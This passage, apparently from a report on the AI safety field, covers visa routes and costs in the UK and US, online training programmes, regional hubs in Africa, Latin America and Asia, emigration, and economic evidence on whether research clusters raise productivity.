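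If she had some evidence of exceptional promise, she could apply for a Global Talent visa instead. The government's *Apply for the Global Talent visa* gives a fee of £766, plus the same surcharge, so three years would cost her £3,871, almost the same as she would pay as a Skilled Worker. Her employer would pay nothing. The endorsement usually takes five to eight weeks and the visa another three. If Tech Nation turned her down, she would have spent £561 on the attempt.

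The advantage of a Global Talent visa would come later, because its holders don't have to find a sponsor or leave if they lose their job. Skilled Worker and H-1B holders generally have about 60 days to do so, which is a serious risk at a charity that depends on one or two funders.

If the Berkeley job were at an exempt research non-profit, she could skip the draw and might start in the spring. If the $100,000 fee were revived, though, it would apply to the non-profit too. If the London employer had no licence, she would probably start there in March or April.

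### What employers can do

One advantage large labs have over small charities is that they can hire somebody in London and, after a year, apply to transfer them to California on an L-1 visa. The L-1 has no lottery and never carried the $100,000 fee, but the person has to be a manager or have specialised knowledge of the company's work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have offices in both places, while a small Berkeley charity has nowhere to transfer people from.

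The labs also have immigration specialists. In 2025 Anthropic was offering $220,000 to $275,000 a year for someone to run its O-1 and green card applications (Anthropic's *Immigration Specialist*). The job included finding opportunities for staff to publish and speak, drafting their recommendation letters and working with outside lawyers. A lab can help its employees build the record that an O-1 requires. This is most useful to people already in the US, such as a graduate on OPT who has three years to become eligible.

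Anthropic promises "every reasonable effort" to get a visa for anyone it makes an offer to, but warns that it can't succeed for every role and every candidate (Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Claude Experiences*). A small charity can hire a lawyer for a single case, but its director may have to learn the rules from scratch and write the letters. Some charities restrict a job to people who already have permission to work.

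This excuse is weaker in Britain, where a charity can get a sponsor licence for £611 in about two months and reuse it for later hires. The government has also announced that it will refund visa fees for some fast-growing technology companies, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration Update* (2026).

An independent researcher living on grants has no employer to sponsor a visa. In the UK, the Global Talent visa is the obvious choice. In the US, an agent can file an O-1 petition for them, and people with strong records can apply for some green cards without an employer, though Indian and Chinese citizens may wait many years for one. A university can sometimes host a researcher who has their own funding, if it is willing to do the paperwork.

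### Partners and rent

Whether someone moves can depend on their partner's career. The partner of a Skilled Worker or Global Talent visa holder can take almost any job in the UK. In the US, the spouse of an H-1B worker usually can't work until the worker is well into the green card process, so a couple who both have careers may have to live on one salary in Berkeley. The spouse of an O-1 holder can't work on a dependent visa. J-1 spouses can apply for permission to work, and L-1 spouses can work.

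The UK charges its fees per person, so if our engineer brought her partner to London for three years, they would pay a total of £7,848 before leaving Bangalore.

Rent soon exceeds the cost of a visa. The average private rent in London was about £2,250 a month in 2025, so the engineer's £3,924 would cover less than two months. Someone earning the reduced Skilled Worker minimum of £33,400 takes home about £27,600 a year, and the average London rent is £27,000 a year, so in practice they would rent a room. A one-bedroom flat in San Francisco cost roughly $3,500 a month in late 2025, and rents were rising. Berkeley is cheaper, but a newcomer would probably still need several thousand dollars for the first month's rent and a deposit.

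Skilled Workers in the UK can currently apply to settle permanently after five years, but the government plans to raise the standard period to ten, according to Osborne Clarke. Some people, including high earners, could qualify sooner under the government's proposals.

### Government jobs

Some jobs require more than permission to work. US federal agencies generally hire only citizens for permanent civil service posts, and security clearance also requires citizenship. A foreign engineer would typically need a green card and then five more years to become a citizen, so a government career in Washington could be a decade or more away.

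The British civil service is more open. Most jobs are open to Irish citizens and to Commonwealth citizens with permission to work, including Indians, Nigerians and Kenyans. Brazilians normally can't apply. The AI Security Institute has encouraged people who don't meet the standard nationality rule to apply anyway, but the clearances for its most sensitive jobs still depend on long residence in the UK.

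### Does the field lose people this way?

Visa problems almost certainly stop some people from doing this work in the US or UK, but nobody seems to have counted them. The evidence is anecdotal. One commenter on an effective altruism forum wrote that many people they considered particularly impactful had to leave Berkeley because of visa problems, but gave no names or numbers.

Foreigners make up a larger share of effective altruists in Britain than in the US, which is consistent with the US being harder to enter. But this is weak evidence about the current rules, because many of them may have moved to Britain before EU citizens began to need visas in 2021.

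In another anecdote, an independent alignment researcher from Canada wanted to settle in one of the hubs for several years. As a Canadian, they could get a special visa for either country, but the American one required a job. They could have moved to London for two years without a job, but saw that as a gamble because they might have had to leave afterwards. They asked other effective altruists whether any organisation sponsored independent researchers, and the best suggestion they had received was to try a university. They said they would also be happy to stay in Canada and work with people remotely.

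## How do people outside the hubs enter the field, and where do they end up?

Someone in Nairobi or Bogotá can take a course in AI safety, do a supervised research project and publish a paper without leaving home. These first steps cost little or nothing, and thousands of people take them every year. Location starts to matter when they look for full-time work. The programmes rarely publish which country their graduates came from or where they live now, so it is hard to trace what happens to them at that stage.

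### Programmes open to people anywhere

Many newcomers start with BlueDot Impact. Its online courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. BlueDot grew out of reading groups at Cambridge University in 2021, according to its *About us* page. Its first AI safety course had 400 students, and more than 10,000 people have taken its courses.

BlueDot says 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. If that were true of all 10,000, about 2,500 people would have found them, more than twice the 1,100 or so staff that McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Some of BlueDot's students go into biosecurity and McAleese's count was probably too low, but BlueDot must also define "impactful" fairly broadly.

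A 30-hour course can teach the main arguments, but it can't show an employer that someone can do research. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) gives better evidence of this, because it pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for three-month projects, part-time and online. Kairos, which runs SPAR, had 309 mentees in 55 countries in autumn 2025.

SPAR has become much more competitive since then. In its latest round it received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one in twelve. Applicants can improve their odds by applying to several projects, since each mentor chooses separately. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. The keenest applicants probably sent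 the most applications, so this gap overstates the benefit. The number of applicants also varied widely by project, with 249 for one and five for another.

AI Safety Camp is similar, but its participants work in teams, for about ten hours a week over three months. It is also cheap to run. Two people organised the ninth camp for 159 participants, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* put the basic cost of the twelfth camp at $126,000.

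The camp has also paid for an outside study of its results, which few other programmes have done. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps. Of these, 21 first published research on AI or AI safety after attending. Some of the 21 already had research experience in related subjects and might have switched anyway. Excluding them leaves eight people who plausibly changed direction after the camp.

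Holton and Yagudin concluded that between 5% and 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. Yagudin is a former participant, so he isn't neutral, though Holton did the investigation independently. Their estimate is still better evidence than BlueDot's 25%, because they tried to exclude people who would have entered the field without help. It doesn't cover the quality of the new researchers' work.

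Apart Research starts with weekend hackathons, in which teams have about 48 hours to produce a short research report. The best teams get four to six weeks of help turning their idea into a proposal, and some then spend four to six months as fellows writing a paper. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) reported that more than 5,000 people had entered the hackathons by November 2025. Of those, 105 had become fellows, and 30 people had found positions at other organisations.

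The 30 positions amount to about one for every 170 participants, but Apart designed the process to drop most people early. A hackathon for 300 people costs Apart about $12,500, or around $40 per person, compared with $5,000 for a fellow. The count of 30 is probably too low, because Apart kept little data on people who took part at local sites.

The BASE fellowship is for Black researchers and practitioners. Ogar (2025), in *Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) Fellowship*, described the spring 2026 programme as 12 weeks, part-time and remote. BASE planned four weeks of training followed by eight weeks of research with a mentor, and then help applying to fellowships such as MATS and Astra. Twenty people took part in the first cohort. BASE hasn't reported how many found jobs.

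BASE has also had very little money. Its *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* says it had raised about $15,000 in 12 months, two-thirds of it from Ryan Kidd of MATS. It was asking for $50,000 to train 40 people in research engineering, or $1,250 each. Kairos, by contrast, has just raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years.

| Programme | Time | What a participant has at the end | When travel is needed |
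|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25 to 40 hours | Basic knowledge of the field | For its separate in-person programmes |
| SPAR | Three months, part-time | A research project and a mentor who knows their work | Not during the programme |
| AI Safety Camp | Three months, ten hours a week | A team project | Not during the programme |
| Apart Research | A weekend, then up to about seven months | A short report, and sometimes a published paper | Never, though some cities have local sites |
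| BASE | 12 weeks, part-time | A research project with a mentor | Not for the fellowship |

### When location begins to matter

These programmes can take a person as far as a first piece of research and a reference from someone in the field. The next step is usually a workshop, fellowship or job, and most of those are in person.

Kairos makes the strongest case for meeting people in person at this stage. It earned its reputation with online mentoring, but now says that short in-person workshops are the best method it knows for getting people who have already heard of AI safety to work on it full-time. It has just taken over a series of these workshops, so it has a reason to favour them. It expected to run six between June and November 2026 with about 30 people at each, for a total of around 180 places, compared with more than 500 in a single round of SPAR.

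People who can't get a visa, currently including most Nigerians, can't attend workshops in the US. BASE plans to hold weekend sessions for its next engineering course at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, California, if it can pay for them. It will keep the online version, but people who live elsewhere will get less help from the teaching staff.

Even remote employers give people a reason to move. Kairos, which works remotely, was recruiting for ten jobs this autumn. It offered up to $195,000 for senior posts, or up to $270,000 for people in the Bay Area. The higher cost of living there accounts for some of the difference. Kairos also describes the Bay Area as the team's "center of gravity".

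Another Kairos project, Talent Commons, could reduce the advantage of living near a hub. It is a database of people who have taken part in AI safety programmes or applied for jobs, and who agree to share that information. An employer in London could use it to find a promising student in Hanoi whom nobody on its staff has met. So far Kairos is testing it with organisations in the US.

### Cape Town

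Local organisers have set up their own centres in several countries, partly so that people don't have to leave to get this kind of help. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with one another. The fellowship ended in April 2026. It had ten fellows, about 1% of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. MATS accepted nearly 6% of applicants for its summer programme.

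The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town had fellows from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the US and Switzerland. People rarely leave the US or Switzerland to train in this field in Africa, and the fact that some fellows did suggests that good mentors attract people even to a city with few employers. But most of the mentors worked abroad, at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. Several foreign funders paid for the programme, and at one point it had enough money for only six fellows, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The organisers had wanted 12 to 15, because one of their main aims was to build an international network of researchers with ties to Cape Town.

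The foundation's account doesn't include where the ten fellows went next, but they had few local employers to choose from. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found that no African country had its own AI safety institute, and that only Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa showed meaningful activity on the subject. Universities are the most likely employers for now. In September 2025, the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched a hub for AI safety, peace and security (TechAfrica News, *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety*, 2025). Nearby Stellenbosch University has held a joint workshop with AI Safety South Africa.

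In a comment on *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, the founder of AI Safety Nigeria wrote that the African field was "more alive than it appears from the outside" and that the main problem was visibility. Visibility matters for jobs because employers in this field rely heavily on recommendations from people they know.

### Buenos Aires and Bogotá

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) depends on 16 volunteers. According to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, its grants covered day-to-day costs, but their terms ruled out salaries. It had recently managed to hire someone part-time for operations.

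BAISH also advertises a six-month research programme that takes 20 hours a week and pays $600 a month. The total, $3,600, is a little over half of what a MATS fellow gets in one month. BAISH has sister projects that could eventually provide jobs or contacts, including a research group at the University of Buenos Aires and a directory of AI safety experts across Latin America.

BAISH's fundraising page lists ten jobs that people connected with the hub appear to hold. They include a professorship at the University of Buenos Aires, posts at Apart and Epoch AI, which are both remote organisations, a postdoctoral position in Oxford, and a fellowship at the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The list is short and presumably shows the hub's greatest successes, but it suggests that some people from Buenos Aires enter the field locally, some remotely and some by moving abroad.

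*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes a much smaller effort in Colombia in unusual detail. The hackathon had 17 local sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Gelves, a political scientist with a full-time job, had six weeks to organise the one in Bogotá. He used AI agents to build the website, find local technology groups and write to about 50 professors.

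He had room for about 40 people, and 179 applied. He accepted around 60 and 33 came, most of whom had never done AI safety research. They spent the weekend in a rented house and worked on subjects such as drone attacks by armed groups in Colombia and social bias in language models. The event drew 216 entries from all regions, and theirs earned four of the 13 awards and honourable mentions.

The weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 per person, excluding any pay for Gelves. Of the 16 participants who answered a survey afterwards, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves advises some caution about that figure, since people who have just enjoyed an intense weekend tend to be optimistic. He thinks the hub has enough talent and could find enough money for events, but nobody has time to help people between events. He has an interest in this conclusion because he was looking for funding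 to do that job full-time, but BAISH describes the same problem.

### Asia and continental Europe

The hackathon also drew many people in Asia. New Delhi had the most projects of any site, with 21, and Bengaluru had 14. In Vietnam, Ho Chi Minh City had 11, Hanoi had five and Da Nang had one. Judges placed four of the Ho Chi Minh City projects in the top fifth overall, as many as from the two Indian cities combined. One weekend is a poor basis for ranking cities, and the totals depend more on which cities had an energetic organiser than on how many people there could do this work.

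The results also suggest that a very good team can manage without a local group, though one may help the average team a little. By Gelves's figures, teams in the 17 host cities produced 129 of the 216 projects but only two of the six winners. One of the other winning teams worked from Cali, Colombia, without a local site. However, about 23% of host-city projects reached the top fifth, compared with roughly 15% of the others.

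Asian graduates have few job options because remote employers' time zone rules put them at a disadvantage and the labs' offices in Asia mostly do sales and support. OpenAI's applied AI laboratory in Singapore may be the best prospect for engineers who want to stay in the region, though not for those who want to do safety research.

Europeans have an easier time. ML4Good runs eight-day bootcamps around the world in technical subjects and governance, and had four more planned for summer 2026. It normally wants participants to live in or near a bootcamp's region, but its European bootcamps accept people from the whole continent. EU citizens can then work in any other member state without a visa, so somebody from Warsaw could join one of the two research groups in Prague or, with the right background, the European AI Office in Brussels. Both Prague groups are small, though, so many Europeans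 still look to London.

### Where do graduates go?

To answer this question, each programme would need to publish where its participants lived when they applied, where they lived a year or two later, and whether they worked in an office or remotely. None of the five online programmes has published this. BlueDot gives the percentage of participants with jobs, Kairos and Apart give totals, and BASE gives neither.

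Kairos at least explains how it identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for them, and staff checked each one. Kairos thinks the total is conservative. Its list must include employers, so it could probably add a country for most people without much work.

AI Safety Camp's record comes closest to showing where people end up. Holton and Yagudin quote a list of the positions its participants had gone on to hold by early 2024. It contains 22 jobs, not counting founder roles, internships and short contracts. About 17 were at organisations based mainly in the UK or the Bay Area, such as Apollo Research, Conjecture, Redwood Research and GovAI. The rest were at organisations that work mostly online or in several places, such as Apart and EleutherAI.

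Roughly three-quarters of the jobs participants got from an online programme were with employers in the hubs. Some of these people may have already lived in London or Berkeley, and others may have worked remotely, so the share who moved could be much lower. But the organisers describe the programme as being for people outside the hubs. If most of the participants who got these jobs did come from elsewhere, many of them must have relocated.

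It is even harder to say how many people leave the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* doubts that more than 80% of all fellows stay, and suggests that the share is probably lower for short or remote programmes. Holton and Yagudin found that about a third of the 101 people they looked up had published nothing related to AI, not even a blog post. Some of them may work in policy or operations, where people publish less, but a fair number probably tried the subject and went back to what they were doing before. That is not a bad result for someone who spent ten hours a week on it for three months, but it is much worse for someone who quit a job first. Kairos says that more people are now leaving well-paid jobs or dropping out of university to do this work.

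### People who don't do technical research

People often complain that the openings available worldwide are mostly for programmers and scientists. Apart says it aims to turn technical talent into published researchers, and BASE is raising money for engineering training. Lawyers and economists can start with BlueDot or SPAR, which cover governance, but they have fewer places to go afterwards.

This is odd, because employers say they are short of such people. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's biggest gap had shifted from researchers to generalists, who run programmes, manage projects and start organisations. MATS has since decided to add a training track for founders and organisers.

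*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the employers' reasons. People who run fellowships have to judge which applicants are promising and which research matters. Even junior staff need a wide network and a good sense of how the field works, which they can't get from reading. The review's author learnt this during a six-month fellowship in the Bay Area, and can't imagine having managed without a similar experience.

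Research is also easier to assess from a distance. An employer can run a stranger's code and check the results, but it can't easily tell from a CV whether someone in Accra would handle a difficult mentor well. Paid work tests, like those Rethink Priorities uses, partly solve this. Requiring context is reasonable for jobs that consist largely of judging people and projects, though it may sometimes be an excuse for hiring friends.

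Many policy jobs require citizenship. In January 2026 a Latin American reader of an effective altruism forum asked, in *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, whether people like them would have to move to the US to make a big impact. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* concedes that Brazil can't regulate American AI companies, but argues that national policies still affect what other countries do. It suggests that one government could be the first to endorse a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

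The Bogotá hackathon suggests that policy people may have better prospects at home than engineers. Gelves found excellent governance mentors in the city, including a former UN arms investigator and a co-author of Colombia's ethical framework for AI, but his best technical mentors could only join online. The local policy experts mostly worked for UN agencies, think tanks and other employers that rarely appear on AI safety job boards, so a graduate who searches only those boards would miss these employers.

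### Does emigration drain local talent?

Some people think the system does harm by training the best students in poorer countries and then moving them to rich ones. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) makes this argument about AI in general. Large companies in rich countries pay more and have better equipment, so universities and firms elsewhere can't keep their best people. Those who leave aren't there to teach the next group, which makes it even harder to build local research. The companies that hire them attract more investment and still more talent.

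Okolo and Raji cite an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, with the US attracting the most. MacroPolo based the estimate on researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. By the same method, the share was 55% in 2019, so top researchers were becoming less likely to leave home, probably in large part because China had more good jobs. The figure includes moves between rich countries, such as from Germany to Switzerland or from Canada to the US, so it doesn't measure how many researchers Kenya or Colombia loses. It also predates the latest American visa restrictions, which may have reduced migration further.

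The opposing view is that a chance to emigrate persuades many more people to train than will ever leave. There is good evidence for this in other professions. Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that nursing schools in the Philippines expanded after the US made more visas available to foreign nurses in the early 2000s. For each nurse who emigrated, about nine additional nurses qualified. Exam pass rates fell, but the country still ended up with more nurses. Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales found something similar in India, where students learnt computer science in the hope of an American job. The US limited visas, so many of them stayed and helped to build India's software industry.

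AI safety meets half of the conditions that made this work. Online programmes can expand quickly, and the number of applicants to SPAR shows that plenty of people want to train. But there are few local jobs for them. Filipino nurses who stayed could work in Filipino hospitals, and Indian programmers could work for Indian firms, whereas a safety researcher who stays in Lusaka has almost nobody to work for, except online. Unless remote jobs or local institutes grow, most people who train and stay will use their skills for something else. Their countries may well gain good software engineers, but AI safety will gain little.

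Emigrants can also help from abroad. At the Bogotá event, a Colombian research engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk by video, and other mentors joined online from Europe. Gelves thinks that seeing successful people from their own country made the biggest difference to the quality of his applicants. But he also writes that most of Colombia's best technical people in AI safety live abroad, and the technical teams told him they needed more help in person.

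There is less evidence that emigrants send money back to the field in their home countries. Migrants from poorer countries send large sums to their families, but that money doesn't fund research groups. Gelves's weekend cost $3,430, which a single engineer at a frontier lab could easily cover, yet nearly all of the money came from Apart.

How much a country loses probably depends on who leaves. When a junior researcher moves from Buenos Aires to London, the local group loses a member it could not have employed and gains a contact. An experienced organiser is much harder to replace. In Bogotá one volunteer ran nearly everything, and in Buenos Aires 16 people run the group in their spare time. Anyone good enough to build such a group is also the kind of generalist Kairos is looking for, at a starting salary of at least $105,000. A funder that wanted to keep organisers where they are could start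 by letting local groups pay them.

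## What does the field gain and lose by being concentrated?

A researcher who leaves Buenos Aires for London will find it easier to change jobs, meet funders and start an organisation, but whether she will do better research there is much less certain. The best-known study of that question contained serious errors, and newer studies disagree. There is even less data on the disadvantages of concentration, so people in the field mostly argue about them from experience.

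### Why industries cluster

Economists usually give three reasons why an industry gains from clustering, which go back to Alfred Marshall in 1890. First, employers and specialists share a labour market, so a firm can find a rare skill locally and a worker who loses a job can find another without moving house. Second, a cluster supports specialised services, such as lawyers who handle only researchers' visas. Third, ideas spread more easily because people talk to each other. Marshall wrote that in such places the secrets of a trade were "as it were in the air", a line quoted in *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026).

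The spread of ideas is the hardest of these benefits to measure. It also matters most here, because it alone would make a researcher better at her work and not just easier to employ.

### Moretti's inventors

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 American inventors through their patents. The ten largest clusters had 69% of the country's computer science inventors and 77% of its semiconductor inventors. Moretti found that the same inventor produced more patents when surrounded by more inventors in the same field. His main estimate implies about 5% more patents in a cluster twice as large, and 17% more in one ten times as large.

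The two groups have about 10 technical staff in Prague and about 283 in the Bay Area. If safety research followed the same pattern as patents, a researcher who moved from Prague to the Bay Area would produce 25% more, while one who moved there from London would produce only 6% more.

But able people may move to big clusters just as their careers are taking off, in which case they would have patented more anyway. A local subsidy could also both attract inventors and raise their output. Moretti tested for the first problem by comparing inventors' output before and after they moved, and for the second by using hiring in other cities to isolate cluster growth that local conditions hadn't caused.

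Neither test holds up. In July 2026 the American Economic Review, which had published the study, printed a comment by Wiebe (2026) that identified an error in each. The first test didn't use the change in cluster size that comes from moving, and when Wiebe corrected this, he found no effect. Because of a coding mistake, the second test subtracted one city's figures from another's instead of comparing the same city over time. The corrected result was not statistically significant.

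Wiebe leaves open the possibility that clusters have an effect, since the patent data may record many moves wrongly, which could hide it. In his account of the work, *Moretti replication published in AER*, he says that inventors in bigger clusters patent more, but that cluster size may not be the cause. He started checking Moretti's paper because Coefficient Giving hired him to extend it. The paper was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing policy grants.

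### The place or the employer?

Murata and Nakajima dealt with the sorting problem differently, using tax differences between US states to predict where top inventors would move between 1977 and 2009. When a state raises taxes on high incomes, some of its best inventors leave, for reasons that have little to do with conditions in the places they move to. One extra arrival raised patenting by local inventors by 6%. The gain was 4% among those who neither worked for the newcomer's employer nor shared a patent with the newcomer, which suggests that ideas do spread between organisations.

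This is probably a poor guide to the Bay Area. The average commuting zone in the study got a top inventor about once every two and a half years, while the area around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, got about 22 a year, so one more can hardly matter as much there. A tax rise in New Jersey might also lead whole firms to move to California with their top inventors.

Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities*. They matched patents to the employment histories of more than 500,000 inventors, so they could see when somebody changed jobs even in years without a patent. A 10% increase in the number of inventors at a firm was associated with 2.2% more patent output per inventor, weighted by citations. Having more inventors elsewhere in the city also seemed to help, but the apparent benefit shrank by more than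 half when Jin and colleagues compared each inventor only with their own past, and disappeared when they also accounted for differences between firms.

The two results may be compatible. One brilliant newcomer could teach a city's inventors something that a hundred ordinary newcomers would not. But if Jin and colleagues are right, an engineer should care more about joining a strong team than about which city it is in, and Anthropic's researchers in Zurich could do about as well as those in San Francisco if the team there grows large enough. However, Jin and colleagues matched only about a third of inventors to a career history, and patents are a poor proxy for research on topics such as deception in AI models.

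Ideas can also spread between cities through big employers. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024) report in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* that 80.7% of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in another cluster. Someone who picks up an idea in San Francisco can email it to colleagues in London, but a safety charity with one office has to learn about it some other way.

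There is some direct evidence that chance meetings matter. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used phone location data to see when employees of different Silicon Valley companies were in the same café, school or waiting room. To separate chance encounters from meetings that companies arrange with people they want to learn from, the economists predicted chance encounters from the movements of people in unrelated industries who worked next door. Without such encounters, Silicon Valley inventors would cite one another about 8% less in their patents, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Role of Chance Encounters in Silicon Valley Innovation*.

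This study comes closest to measuring what people in Berkeley say they gain from living there, although people whose phones were in the same café may not have spoken, and more citations don't necessarily mean more inventions. The estimated effect of losing Google's or Apple's office workers was tiny, perhaps because people on a huge campus with free food seldom run into outsiders. METR and Apollo also feed their staff, which might limit their contact with outsiders too.

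### Moves between AI firms

Ideas also travel when people change employer. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between listed companies in the US, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by keywords.

AI hiring became much more concentrated. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers took 55.8% of those who moved in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The figure for other workers was about 83% throughout, so AI was moving towards the level of concentration found elsewhere. But the leading firms changed more often in AI than in other fields. In the US, 73% of the most central firms in AI hiring kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% for other kinds of work.

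Firms that rose sharply in this network were later worth about 10% more than similar firms that hadn't. Li and colleagues warn that the hiring may not have caused the gain, because good prospects may attract both workers and investors.

The study is about firms and can't settle questions about cities. It assigns each company to the region of its headquarters, so a researcher's move from Google's London office to Meta's would count as American. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was a listed company in those years. It does suggest that a new employer can join the leading group, which is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to start one outside the usual hubs.

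### What closeness does for AI safety

Of the benefits of concentration, people in the field can describe the shared labour market most concretely. In 2020 a MIRI employee who posts under the name mingyuan wrote *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a case for keeping the Berkeley hub. By then mingyuan and Oliver Habryka, who had led the relaunch of LessWrong, had each worked at four organisations in the rationalist and effective altruist world. Neither could have done that in a city with only one such employer. Having other employers nearby also makes it less risky to take a job at a fragile charity, particularly for someone whose visa depends on having a job.

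Specialised services matter too, though nobody seems to have studied them in this field. Jones, the Anthropic engineer, thought that the biggest obstacle for an organisation new to the H-1B would be finding and keeping an immigration lawyer. In Berkeley, such an organisation's director can ask a charity in the same building to recommend one.

Habryka thinks he probably wouldn't have relaunched LessWrong if he hadn't known another contributor, Vaniver, socially. Vaniver had laid the groundwork while living in Austin, Texas, and by his account it helped a lot that he occasionally flew in to see people at reunions and winter parties. Habryka made the decision at a house party around New Year, a few months after Vaniver had moved to the Bay Area. Living in the same city made it easier to meet everyone whose agreement they needed, but Vaniver isn't sure that video calls would have failed.

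Jin and colleagues found some statistical evidence that large research teams produce founders. When a firm had twice as many inventors, each was about 10% more likely to start a company within five years. This fits the founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI employees, but again the effect is tied to the employer rather than the city.

Access to lab staff and models is a weaker reason to live in a hub than it sounds, because a lab can let an outside tester use an unreleased model over the internet. The hard part is persuading the lab to trust the tester, and meeting its staff presumably helps. Vaniver was doing research in 2020 that he didn't publish by default, and said that the concentration of people in the Bay Area had made it possible. That is one person's experience, but it seems that living nearby would matter for secret work, because strangers can't read about it.

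Living in a hub can also improve access to funders. Jones wrote that the cost of living in London or San Francisco is "dwarfed by access to capital" and to the people who gather there, and wished he had moved to both sooner. He added that his background as a financial trader and machine-learning researcher skewed his view. An introduction at dinner is probably most useful to somebody seeking a large grant from a funder that doesn't take applications, and much less useful to somebody who needs $7,000 from BlueDot.

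Concentration helps the field influence government more in London than in the Bay Area. Ministers, the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and several safety charities are all in London. The Bay Area is a five-hour flight from Washington, so concentrating there adds little influence over federal policy.

### Thinking alike

Sharing a house or office makes it easier to overcount the evidence for an opinion, because people rarely keep track of where the opinion came from. If ten friends in Berkeley all got the idea that AI will transform the world within three years from the same two people, someone who hears it from each of the ten may count ten pieces of evidence when there are closer to two.

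Some residents think the surrounding city makes it worse. One, replying to mingyuan, found Berkeley so left-wing that they could speak freely only with other rationalists. Another replied that university, start-up and programming circles had been decent alternatives. A third commenter worried more about the group than about individuals, because a group can't reach true conclusions that its members are afraid to say aloud.

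People in the same hub can disagree about what to do and still share assumptions that an outsider would question, such as that AI much smarter than people is coming soon. The Bay Area contains both MIRI, which wants AI development to stop, and Anthropic, which develops AI, and twenty years of socialising there haven't settled that disagreement. Rethink Priorities' survey of effective altruists asks about both location and priorities, so somebody could check whether people in hubs think more alike. They would face Moretti's problem, since people who already agreed may have been the ones who moved.

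### Friends, landlords and employers

Before the pandemic, mingyuan estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area. People had several times mapped all their friendships and working relationships for fun, and each map formed a single connected network. mingyuan considers this a strength because it gives people close friends and partners, who keep them stable and productive.

Concentration also means that somebody can lose their home and social life over a quarrel at work. A fellow may live in a room her programme provides, need a reference from her mentor, and have friends who all hope to work for that mentor. She would need to be very sure of herself to complain. One person on the forum thread *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* had been very unhappy during years in the Bay Area, partly because of the social scene, and refused to spend what might be their last years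 "being miserable".

Moving to a small town wouldn't solve this, and might make it worse. A research group there would have the same overlaps, but without the other employers and friends available in a big city. A Londoner on the same thread thought London was better than the Bay on every point the unhappy resident had raised. Employers can also reduce the pressure, for example by giving fellows money for rent instead of a room, or by paying someone outside the community to hear complaints.

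All of this is testimony, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. People who left on bad terms are also probably less likely than others to describe it on the forums.

### Governments outside the hubs

A field concentrated in the US and UK gets to know those two governments well, but other governments are writing AI rules too. Okolo and Raji count about 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. In December 2024, four combined AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives. One of them requires risk assessment but doesn't sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and has few technical specifications. Two or three people in Abuja who knew how to test a model could be very useful to whoever redrafts it.

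A small field has good reason to concentrate its policy staff in the US and UK when it wants to influence rules for training frontier models. The US can compel a lab in San Francisco to act, which Nigeria can't, and Britain has some hold over Google DeepMind. The case is weaker for treaties, which need many signatures, and it doesn't help with China, where the American and British hubs have little influence.

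### Countries with few people in the room

Few effective altruists come from low- and middle-income countries. Okolo and Raji report that most of these countries are also underrepresented at the leading AI research conferences, and that systems trained mainly on Western data often work badly elsewhere.

A technical fix developed in Berkeley would benefit people in Lagos whether or not a Nigerian worked on it, because a catastrophe would hit everybody. The field's concentration probably matters more for which dangers people choose to work on. The African Union's 2024 strategy groups the risks of AI under the environment, the systems themselves (such as bias and weak data protection), social structures (such as unemployment) and African values. Loss of control over advanced AI, which occupies much of the field in Berkeley, isn't among the main headings, so African policymakers and Berkeley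 researchers might learn from each other's priorities.

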